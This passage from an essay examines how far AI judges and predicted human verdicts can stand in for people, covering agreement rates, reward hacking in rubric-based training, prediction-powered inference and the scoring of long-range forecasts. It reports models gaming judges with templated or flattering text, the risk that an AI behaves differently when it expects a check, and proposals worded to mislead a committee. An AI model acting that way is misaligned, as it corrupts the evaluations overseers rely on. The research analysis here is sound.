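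Developers can also skip the special training and ask a general-purpose AI model to judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two main ways to do this. The judge can pick the better of two answers or score a single answer. Comparing pairs requires many comparisons when there are many systems to rank, while single scores can miss small differences.

Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be that the answer tells the user when to call an ambulance. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, score an answer $y$ to a question $x$ by the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as satisfied:

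$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge considers it satisfied and 0 if not. An answer that satisfies criteria with weights 5 and 3 but misses one with weight 2 scores 0.8. The rubric already contains part of the human judgment, so the AI judge only has to predict whether a person would mark each criterion as satisfied.

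### How often proxies agree with experts

Experts disagree with each other, so researchers usually compare how well a proxy agrees with experts to how well the experts agree among themselves. Several recent benchmarks report both. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), experts compare a model's work with a professional's. *PRBench* (2025) and *MKA* (2026) apply rubrics to professional tasks, and *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) scores answers to business cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) gives these figures for a benchmark in which physicians judged AI answers to health questions.

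| Source | What counts as agreement | AI judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Same pass or fail verdict | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *GDPval* | Same preference, with half credit if one side calls a tie | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Same verdict on a criterion | 55–75% | 55–75% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within ten points | 40% | 46.7% |
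| *PRBench* | Kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The AI judges come close to the experts in every row, and the results differ much more between tasks than between judges and experts. Results are worse on long research reports, where *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that the best AI judge scored 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 12 points short of the best human agreement.

A proxy that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other may still be worse than an expert. When one expert is harsh and another generous, their errors partly cancel in the average. The AI judge of business cases was 6.4 points more lenient than people on average, and scoring more answers won't remove that bias.

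A proxy can also agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, so some of these papers are wrong to treat the experts' agreement as a ceiling. Suppose each expert departs from the majority view on 20% of cases, independently of the others. Two experts then agree on 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²), but a proxy that always predicted the majority view would agree with each of them on 80%. A proxy that only matches the experts' rate of agreement may therefore have a lot of room to improve.

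Agreement also varies from case to case, which the averages don't show. Physicians split on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases, mostly the borderline ones. In *GDPval*, both kinds of agreement were highest for weaker models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. The AI judge, which was based on OpenAI's GPT-5, did worse on the work of capable OpenAI models. A judge's accuracy on older models may therefore not hold for newer, more capable ones.

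Small changes in a judge's setup can greatly change its results. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of answers fixed and changed only the example verdicts in the judge's instructions. When most of the examples were acceptances, the answers' measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one benchmark. Tilting the examples equally far toward rejection had no comparable effect.

AI judges can come to agree more with one another without agreeing more with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found this after clarifying rubrics without using any human verdicts. Adding judges may not help either. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the best AI judge matched the majority of three experts on 75.3% of research plans, while a majority vote of three AI judges matched it on 69.2%. With only 100 plans, that difference could be chance, but it gives no reason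 to think that a vote among AI judges can replace asking people.

### Why agreement falls when a system trains against the proxy

All these figures come from answers that nobody had tailored to the judge. Training changes that. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon,$$

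where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is the judge's bias toward things like length or flattery, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Training raises $J$ by whatever route is easiest. If adding a confident summary is easier than getting the medicine right, much of the increase will come from $B$.

Just picking the highest-scoring answer causes a milder version of this problem. Suppose quality and the judge's errors are independent and follow the same bell curve. If we pick the top answer out of a thousand, on average half of its lead in score over a typical answer is quality and half is error in its favor. The pick is still better than a typical answer, but by less than its score suggests. Training can do more damage, because a model that has run out of ways to improve its answers can keep adding whatever the judge overrates, even if that makes the answers worse. *Chasing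 the Tail* (2025) argues that the judge's accuracy among the best answers is what matters, and that its accuracy over all answers can be a poor guide to this.

Yang and colleagues observed this when they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on medical questions with a cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. At first both scores rose. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in reward models in 2022.

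The stronger judge is also an AI and may be wrong. But if it were just harsher, its scores would have been lower throughout, rather than falling while the other judge's rose. The trained model's answers had also become repetitive and template-like, which is consistent with it having learned shortcuts.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows that a grader's agreement with a panel before training can reveal little about how reliable the grader will be once a model is trained against it. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three leading AI models on 82.9% of medical criteria. The researchers then trained the model against GPT-4o-mini and looked only at criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly started to credit. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and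 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. The most common error was to credit a two-part criterion when the answer satisfied only one part.

A better judge helped a lot. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel about 92% of the time, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of new credits in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, with no upward trend. GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models, so the results with it are probably close to the worst case for a developer today. But a better judge can't fix a rubric that omits something people care about. AI judges given the rubric preferred even the model trained with the stronger judge to the original, while judges that saw no rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

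Yang and colleagues tried leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut would work every time. On science questions, this reduced the fall from 21.5 points to 18.0 and 16.4 respectively. The change is worth making because it takes almost no extra effort, but most of the decline remains.

An AI that searches for proposals it predicts the committee would approve is also optimizing against a proxy, even if nobody retrains it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program that only rewrote a model's instructions ended up making the model open every explanation with words that the judge scored highly, which raised the score without improving the explanations. So Steiner's condition, "if the prediction is accurate", has to hold for the proposals the AI ends up choosing, and accuracy on ordinary proposals, which is much easier to achieve, doesn't guarantee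 that.

### How few human verdicts can anchor many machine ones

Suppose a developer draws 300 of a proxy's verdicts at random, has people judge the same cases, and finds no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate were 1%, the chance of this would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. So the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. For $n$ verdicts without a disagreement, the bound is the value of $p$ that solves

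$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Checking the proxy against human judgment takes about the same number of human reviews whether it has judged ten thousand cases or ten billion. In *GDPval*, experts took 109 minutes on average to review a piece of work, at a cost of about $86. At that rate, 300 reviews would take 545 hours and cost about $26,000, which is a lot for one evaluation but very little for a system that millions of people use.

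A perfect match is too much to hope for where experts disagree with each other. In *GDPval*, even a second expert would fail the test within a few cases. The developer can then estimate how far the proxy is off and correct for it, using a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The estimate is the proxy's average verdict on a large sample plus the average difference between people and the proxy on a small one:

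$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j - f(X_j)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the proxy's verdict, $Y$ is the human verdict, and both are 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Say the proxy approves 82% of 10,000 outputs. On a separate random sample of 200, both the proxy and people give verdicts:

| | People approve | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy approves | 142 | 18 |
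| Proxy rejects | 6 | 34 |

The proxy approves 80% of this sample and people approve 74%, so the proxy overestimates approval by 6 percentage points. Subtracting this from 82% gives a corrected approval rate of 76%.

To find the uncertainty, note that the difference $Y-f$ is −1 in 18 cases, +1 in 6 and 0 in the rest. Its variance is 24/200 − 0.06² = 0.1164. The variance of the proxy's verdicts on the large sample is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.1476. The standard error is therefore

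$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1164}{200}+\frac{0.1476}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.024,$$

or 2.4 percentage points. The 200 human verdicts alone would give 74% with a standard error of 3.1 points, and it would take a little over 300 of them to do as well as the combination. The proxy's uncorrected 82% lies outside the 95% interval around the corrected rate, which runs from about 71% to 81%.

The proxy reduces the standard error modestly, and more machine verdicts would hardly reduce it further. Running the proxy on a million outputs would leave the standard error at 2.4 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 comparisons. If the proxy had disagreed with people on 40 of the 200 cases instead of 24, with the same net difference, the standard error would be 3.2 points, slightly higher than without the proxy.

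Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, analyze a version that avoids this problem by giving the proxy a weight $\lambda$, in practice between 0 (ignore it) and 1 (the formula above). The best weight depends on how closely the proxy's verdicts track people's. In this example it is about 0.72, which gives an estimate of 75.4% with a standard error of 2.3 points.

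Both versions require people to judge a random sample rather than only the suspicious cases. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) finds suspicious answers by giving a model's answer a higher score when a second model assigns it a lower probability. On a broad multiple-choice test, a wrong answer scored higher than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for a score based on the first model's own uncertainty. This is a sensible way to find errors to fix, but if people review only the high-scoring answers, they will see far more errors than usual and none of those that both models share, so the developer also needs a random sample.

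The corrected rate is also only an average. The developer learns from it that people would reject about 24% of the outputs, but not which ones. This is a problem for Steiner's argument, because he wants the predicted committee to guide important decisions, and a good average over thousands of minor decisions is weak evidence about a major one.

### Samples unlike the cases that matter

A proxy can work on one kind of case and fail on another that looks similar. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether an AI judge could replace a human reviewer of answers to German law problems. When compared with one expert, the judge passed the test on answers written by people and failed it on answers written by AI models. The study had few reviewers, but a developer who wants to grade AI models would still need to validate the judge on AI answers. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* matched 80% of the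 reference labels on the 15 sets of cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full suite.

Rare cases are harder to check. If one request in 10,000 comes from someone in a medical emergency, a random sample of 300 will most likely contain none. The proxy could be wrong about every emergency and still pass with no disagreements. The usual remedy is to sample emergencies separately, but this works only for dangers that someone has thought of and can identify.

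Training also makes old samples obsolete, because it moves a model toward answers that the judge overrates. The 82.9% agreement that Mahmoud and colleagues measured was accurate for the model before training. A developer who trains against a proxy therefore needs people to keep judging the model's current answers during training.

A capable system might also behave differently when it expects a check. Christiano's scheme assumes that the predictor can't tell how the coin will land. Bridgers worries that an AI could learn to recognize whether it is in training or in use. If it does, even a random sample of its behavior in training could mislead us about its behavior in use.

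### Judges whom the system has influenced

Prediction-powered inference corrects the proxy toward the verdicts people actually gave, whatever their reasons. For example, a travel assistant might learn to describe shabby hotels charmingly. The proxy and the reviewers would give the descriptions the same high ratings, because the reviewers read the same text and never visit the hotels. With no measured difference between the ratings, the method would make no correction, even though the hotels would still disappoint guests.

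This weakens Steiner's claim that a predicted committee is harder to manipulate. An AI can't personally lobby a predicted committee, but the proposal itself can still mislead. If a cleverly worded proposal would fool the real committee, an accurate prediction is that the committee will approve it. An AI that can freely test thousands of wordings against its prediction, with nobody watching, may be more likely to find one that works.

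For some questions, people can keep an AI's answer from influencing them by giving their own first. A program then only has to measure how close the two answers are. This works for estimating a repair bill, but not for judging a plan that none of those people could have come up with.

### Verdicts that people reach only by deliberating

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use the same rubric to rate 360 AI replies to messages about mental health. The psychiatrists' agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where researchers usually want at least 0.40, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each gave a coherent account of their approach. One prioritized safety, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasized the person's culture.

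It is unclear what a proxy should predict here. If it learns the average rating, it will predict a compromise that may match none of the three psychiatrists' views. It could learn to predict each of them separately, but then someone has to decide whose view to follow. The three might agree on a reply if they discussed it, but they gave their ratings separately, so the data contain no examples of how such a discussion ends.

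Christiano proposes collecting those examples. When a system consults people on very few decisions, they have time to deliberate at length over each one, and the predictor can learn from the result. He also suggests testing the AI by recording the circumstances of a decision, having people deliberate about it thoroughly, and checking whether the AI or a person deciding on the spot came closer to the conclusion they reached.

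The best argument for prediction seems to be that a reviewer who has 30 seconds to approve an answer is also only predicting what they would conclude after careful thought, and may do it badly. If an AI predicts people's considered judgments better than their own snap judgments do, insisting on the snap judgments makes the outcome less faithful to what people think.

The argument works only if deliberation has a predictable outcome. A committee's conclusion may depend on who speaks first or what its members read the week before, in which case a predictor can at most offer something like "60% of such committees would approve." Besides approving or rejecting, committees ask questions, notice that two objections have the same cause, and send back plans that nobody had proposed. A predictor would have to reproduce all of that, and checking whether it had would require samples of long discussions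 instead of single verdicts.

Apart from who is entitled to decide, replacing people with a prediction of their judgment could change the judgment being predicted. Many voters follow the news and argue with their friends partly because they know they will have to choose. If a perfectly accurate poll replaced the election, some would presumably stop, and the poll would then be predicting the opinions of people who had thought less about the issues.

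## Distant and one-off events: empirical claims whose outcome comes too late to check

We can test a prediction of people's verdicts by collecting more verdicts, but we mostly have to wait to test a forecast that a catastrophe will happen by 2056. The forecast is still about a fact, because whether it comes true depends on whether the catastrophe happens, not on what people think of the forecast today.

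### Why the check is missing

Some claims can't be checked yet because their outcomes are decades away. In 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 34 people how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) could score the 10-year and 25-year answers, but nobody can fully score the 100-year answers until 2097.

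Other claims are about an event that happens only once. A forecaster can still build a record over similar events, such as past presidential elections. The problem is more serious when there are no similar events, as with the first AI system that can do all of its developers' research.

A claim can also be about what would have happened otherwise. If a country requires masks and 300,000 people die of a disease, nobody can observe how many would have died without the requirement. Medical researchers solve this problem by giving a drug to half of a large group of patients and comparing the two halves, but a global treaty can't be tested this way because there is no second world to compare with.

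Acting on a forecast can change the outcome. If forecasters warn of a famine and governments send grain in time, the famine never comes, and the warning looks mistaken even if it was right. A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts, as when customers hear that a bank will fail and withdraw their money. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz as saying that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to "make them be there."

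Testing a claim may also cause the very catastrophe people want to avoid. Nobody should test a country's nuclear deterrent by provoking an attack, for example. People can run exercises and simulations instead, but then they have to judge how closely those resemble a real crisis.

The claim that a policy lowers the risk of catastrophe over thirty years has all five problems. Forecasters quickly learn whether to trust a new hurricane model because hurricane forecasts have almost none of them.

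### What a score needs

The Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, can't be computed until the outcome is known. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a forecaster who gave 90% to an event that happened gets $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$. If the event didn't happen, the same forecast gets 0.81, which is much worse.

The score rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event is 90% likely and says so can expect an average score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If they exaggerate and say 100%, they can expect 0.10, which is worse. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper".

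Now suppose that one forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe within thirty years at 5% and another puts it at 20%:

| | Forecast of 5% | Forecast of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.9025 | 0.64 |
| No catastrophe | 0.0025 | 0.04 |

Nobody will know which row to use until the thirty years are over. Averaging the rows requires knowing the probability of a catastrophe. The first forecaster has the better expected score if the true risk is below 12.5%, and the second if it is above, so we can't rank them without already knowing whose estimate is closer.

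Even knowing the outcome might not help much. If there is no catastrophe, the first forecaster gave 95% to what happened and the second gave 80%. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the outcome favors one forecaster over the other, is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Someone who began by trusting both equally should end up only 54% confident in the first. Favoring the first forecaster by 20 to 1 would take 18 consecutive 30-year periods without a catastrophe, or 540 years, assuming that the risk stays the same and the periods are independent. A single catastrophe would favor the second forecaster by 4 to 1.

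The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes dismissing a risk that comes true much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the catastrophe happens, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% get nearly the same Brier score, 0.998 and 0.980, but their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 4.6. For this reason, Tetlock and his coauthors recommend the logarithmic score for forecasts of catastrophes, though, like the Brier score, it can't be calculated until the outcome is known.

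Their nuclear-war forecasts show how much forecasters' scores can depend on a single event. Experts on nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, put the chance of nuclear use within 25 years at 11% on average, while the other forecasters put it at 18%. Nobody used a nuclear weapon, so the experts scored better. But if we treat those averages as two forecasts, 25 years without nuclear use were only 0.89/0.82, or about 1.09, times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the others'. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have had a Brier score of 0.85 and the others a better 0.73. The two groups also gave almost the same forecast for the whole century, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group to trust would hardly have changed the answer.

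### Early indicators

When an outcome is too distant to check, people can forecast a related event that they can observe sooner. In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers suggest that minor naval clashes in the South China Sea could serve as early warnings of a much larger war. Forecasters predict the number of clashes, someone scores the predictions a year later, and the results help officials judge how the risk of the larger war is changing.

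That last step relies on a link between the clashes and the war, which the score doesn't test. Doctors have long faced this problem. They often can't wait to see whether a drug prevents deaths, so they measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, that they expect to predict deaths. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients who had them were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

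The doctors could discover their mistake because a trial could count deaths within a couple of years. No one can run such a trial for a catastrophe forecast for thirty years from now. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes good proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive". A proxy may also stop tracking the outcome once people use it to judge performance. If a government grades laboratories on how few accidents they report, reports may fall while the number of accidents stays the same.

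### Base rates and past data

Another substitute is a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. If the chance of an event is $f$ each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in $T$ years is

$$1-(1-f)^T.$$

A 1% annual risk therefore becomes 63.4% over a century. People who forget to compound the risk may say 1% or 100%.

Applying the formula is easier than deciding which past events are similar, which someone has to do first. Tetlock and colleagues asked forecasters about countries and groups that seemed plausible candidates for nuclear weapons, and found that 12% of the possible forecasts over 25 years would have come true. If they had included every country, the rate would have been below 2%. Both rates are correct, but an official worried about a particular country needs to know which one applies.

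Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat in the 77 years from Nagasaki to 2022, but this recent base rate of zero rules out very little about the risk of nuclear war. The record is compatible with an annual risk as high as 3.8%, which compounds to 69% over thirty years. This bound comes from the same calculation that bounds a proxy judge's error rate when a sample contains no disagreements.

Researchers can also test a forecasting method on past events by having it "predict" outcomes that are already known. This is quick, but information about the outcome can leak into the forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such studies, describes one in which an AI model did slightly better than a crowd of people on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952 (lower is better). The model was ahead only after the researchers made a statistical adjustment to its forecasts that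 they hadn't made to the crowd's. According to the review, the search engine may also have given some articles the wrong date, so the model could have read about events it was supposed to predict.

People can't forget how the Cold War ended, so a fair test of human forecasters has to use predictions they made at the time. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that old predictions are hard to use because many are too vague to score, and sometimes the agency that measured the relevant quantity has stopped measuring it. A well-designed new study would take at least ten years. A forecasting method that would have worked from 1990 to 2020 may also fail on a technology that didn't exist then.

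### Scoring forecasters against each other

Researchers have also tried to score forecasts without using the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which an organizer recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and wins more money the closer they get. A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and get near the truth does best by working hard to get near it too.

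The team tested this on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online predicted ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of the month. One group could win prizes for being close to the outcome, and another for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. A third group could win prizes only by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate, with median errors 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations below the lottery group's average error. The lottery group's own median error was 0.34 standard deviations below its average, because a few very bad forecasts raised the average. On a second measure, which also took people's uncertainty into account, the group scored against outcomes did slightly better.

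This is encouraging, but the superforecasters on the panel knew that they would be scored against the real outcomes, so the others were trying to match the forecasts of people who were trying to be accurate. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this differs from reciprocal scoring, where neither team is scored against an outcome.

In a second study, two teams of a dozen accurate forecasters predicted American COVID-19 deaths under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The researchers asked what would happen if the government introduced each policy immediately, with everything else the same at first. A simpler question would be misleading. If a government is most likely to require masks when deaths are rising, a forecaster who thinks masks save lives may still expect more deaths with a mask requirement. The two teams converged, and Karger and colleagues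 say the teams' recommendations hold up in hindsight. But nobody could observe what would have happened under the policies the country didn't adopt.

The main weakness is that forecasters can agree without being accurate. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. All three could say zero without doing any work, and none would gain by changing their answer alone. The researchers show that this can't last if one forecaster always works hard and the others know it. Someone who has read an obscure article might also ignore it, assuming the other team hasn't seen it. Large teams make this less of a problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Organizers can also keep the teams anonymous so that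 friends can't coordinate.

None of this helps if both teams make the same honest mistake. The paper's mathematical model assumes that each forecaster's information is right on average. If everyone else underestimates how fast a technology will improve, a forecaster who notices will lose money by saying so.

The economist Dražen Prelec proposed a different method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. A person who chooses answer $k$ gets

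$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} + \alpha\sum_j \bar x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}.$$

Here $\bar x_k$ is the share of people who chose $k$, $\bar y_k$ is the geometric average of the shares that people predicted for it, and $y_j$ is this person's prediction for answer $j$. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second penalizes inaccurate predictions, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that penalty.

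Suppose 40% of experts say that a treaty would lower the risk of war and 60% say that it wouldn't. If the experts had predicted, on average, that 25% would say yes and 75% would say no, the first part of the score gives 0.47 to everyone who said yes and −0.22 to everyone who said no. This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. An expert who believes the treaty would lower the risk will expect more people to say yes than the rest of the group predicts, so an honest yes seems likely to score highest.

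In theory, this method requires a large group whose members start from shared assumptions. Karger and colleagues cite evidence that it makes people more honest in online surveys. But it rewards people for saying what they believe, and experts can sincerely believe something false. A related method, which picks whichever answer is more popular than people predicted, can sometimes find the truth when the majority is wrong. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes, but those who know it is Harrisburg expect others to get it wrong, so "no" is more popular than predicted. This works because some people know the answer, which may not be true for a thirty-year risk.

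### Forecasts that came due

A few long-range forecasts are now old enough to score. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists which countries would acquire nuclear weapons over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked which borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers in 2022.

On nuclear weapons, the specialists forecast better than the others, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They also beat a rule that always predicted the true frequency for each period, which no one could have known in advance. When specialists put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, expertise made no clear difference. The specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, and errors grew with time about two and a half times as fast as for nuclear weapons.

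Some people have predicted some things 25 years ahead better than chance, which skeptics had called impossible. But the evidence is thin. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were proliferation specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. The researchers checked whether a slightly different history would have changed the result, and found that the specialists would have kept their lead even if Iran had also acquired the bomb. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen things that change slowly, and they admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

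The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a more direct attempt to study distant catastrophes. In 2022, its 169 superforecasters and experts predicted threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some as far ahead as 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But the individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the individual forecasts, but no more accurate than continuing the trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, where simple rules are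 hard to beat.

The biggest mistakes were about technology. AI achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

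The researchers had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose views about 2100 to trust. But accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. With only 38 questions, many about related subjects, luck must have affected the rankings, which would hide a weak relationship. More questions resolve in 2030. For now, we can't use the early results to choose between someone who thinks a catastrophe by 2100 is likely and someone who thinks it isn't.

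### AI against the best human forecasters

AI has caught up quickly on questions that resolve soon. The main comparison is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. Its questions come from regularly updated data, such as stock prices, and from forecasting websites and betting markets. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in an earlier round the best model had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters.

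By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. In October, Harford reported that the best AI systems scored 68.8 on the benchmark's index, the typical superforecaster 68.9 and the public 62.8. Even the best forecasters are far from perfect on this index, where always saying 50% scores 50 and being certain and right every time scores 100.

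Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly worked alone and seldom updated. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

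Good Judgment also points out that AI systems can see market prices and may largely copy them. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined this for all 527 forecasters on the benchmark. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they were given, and none, including the superforecasters, beat it after allowing for the number of comparisons. The market questions therefore provide little evidence about whether people or machines can add anything to a price.

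Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the old baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still did better than every AI system.

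The best AI systems are therefore about as good as the best people at this kind of question, and much cheaper. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

### What a good record on short questions is worth

Suppose a government wants to know whether a treaty will reduce the risk of war by 2056. If it would consult superforecasters because of their track record, it has about as much reason to consult an AI system with an equally good one.

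But the record may be a poor guide for either. The tournaments that made superforecasters famous asked about events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance of happening. In response to criticism from the statistician Nassim Taleb, Tetlock and colleagues wrote that there are sound reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to shrink toward zero as events get rarer. Someone who can tell a 30% chance from a 60% chance may be unable to tell 0.1% from 1%. Testing whether they can might take centuries, and we would still have only one run of history to test them on.

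The government's question is also about cause and effect. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how likely a market crash would be if a certain party won an election. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions. Even a good conditional forecast doesn't show that the party's win would cause the crash, because a bad economy may be the reason the party wins.

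The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it again many times to see what would have happened otherwise. This should show whether a forecaster understands the difference between a correlation and a cause, but it won't show whether the forecaster knows what causes wars outside the game.

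Forecasts of AI progress show that people and machines can agree and still be wrong. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated this progress year after year. For example, he says that in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. If a person and an AI have learned from the same articles, they may agree only because they share the same mistake.

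We can also check whether forecasts are consistent with each other without waiting for an outcome. A forecaster who gives a 10% risk over ten years and 8% over twenty has made a mistake. In Tetlock's long-range study, the proliferation specialists compounded risks more sensibly than the others and were also more accurate. An AI can easily compare thousands of its own forecasts this way. But we can't use this check to choose between a forecaster who puts a risk at 0.1% a year and 9.5% a century and one who puts the same risk at 1% and 63.4%, because both are consistent.

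### Human judgment as evidence

A person forecasting a catastrophe, like the doctor reading an X-ray, is judging a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If everyone on Earth agreed that the thirty-year risk was 5%, it could still be 20%. The case for keeping people in the loop is therefore weaker here than it is for values, where human endorsement may be the standard. Human forecasts are only evidence, and we should prefer whatever gives better evidence.

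Organizations could build longer track records for both people and AI by collecting their forecasts today for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead and scoring them as they come due. Developers could also test AI in a way that no living person could be tested, by training a model only on text written before 1990 and scoring its forecasts of the next thirty years. This test would be imperfect, since later information might slip into the training data and old text is scarce.

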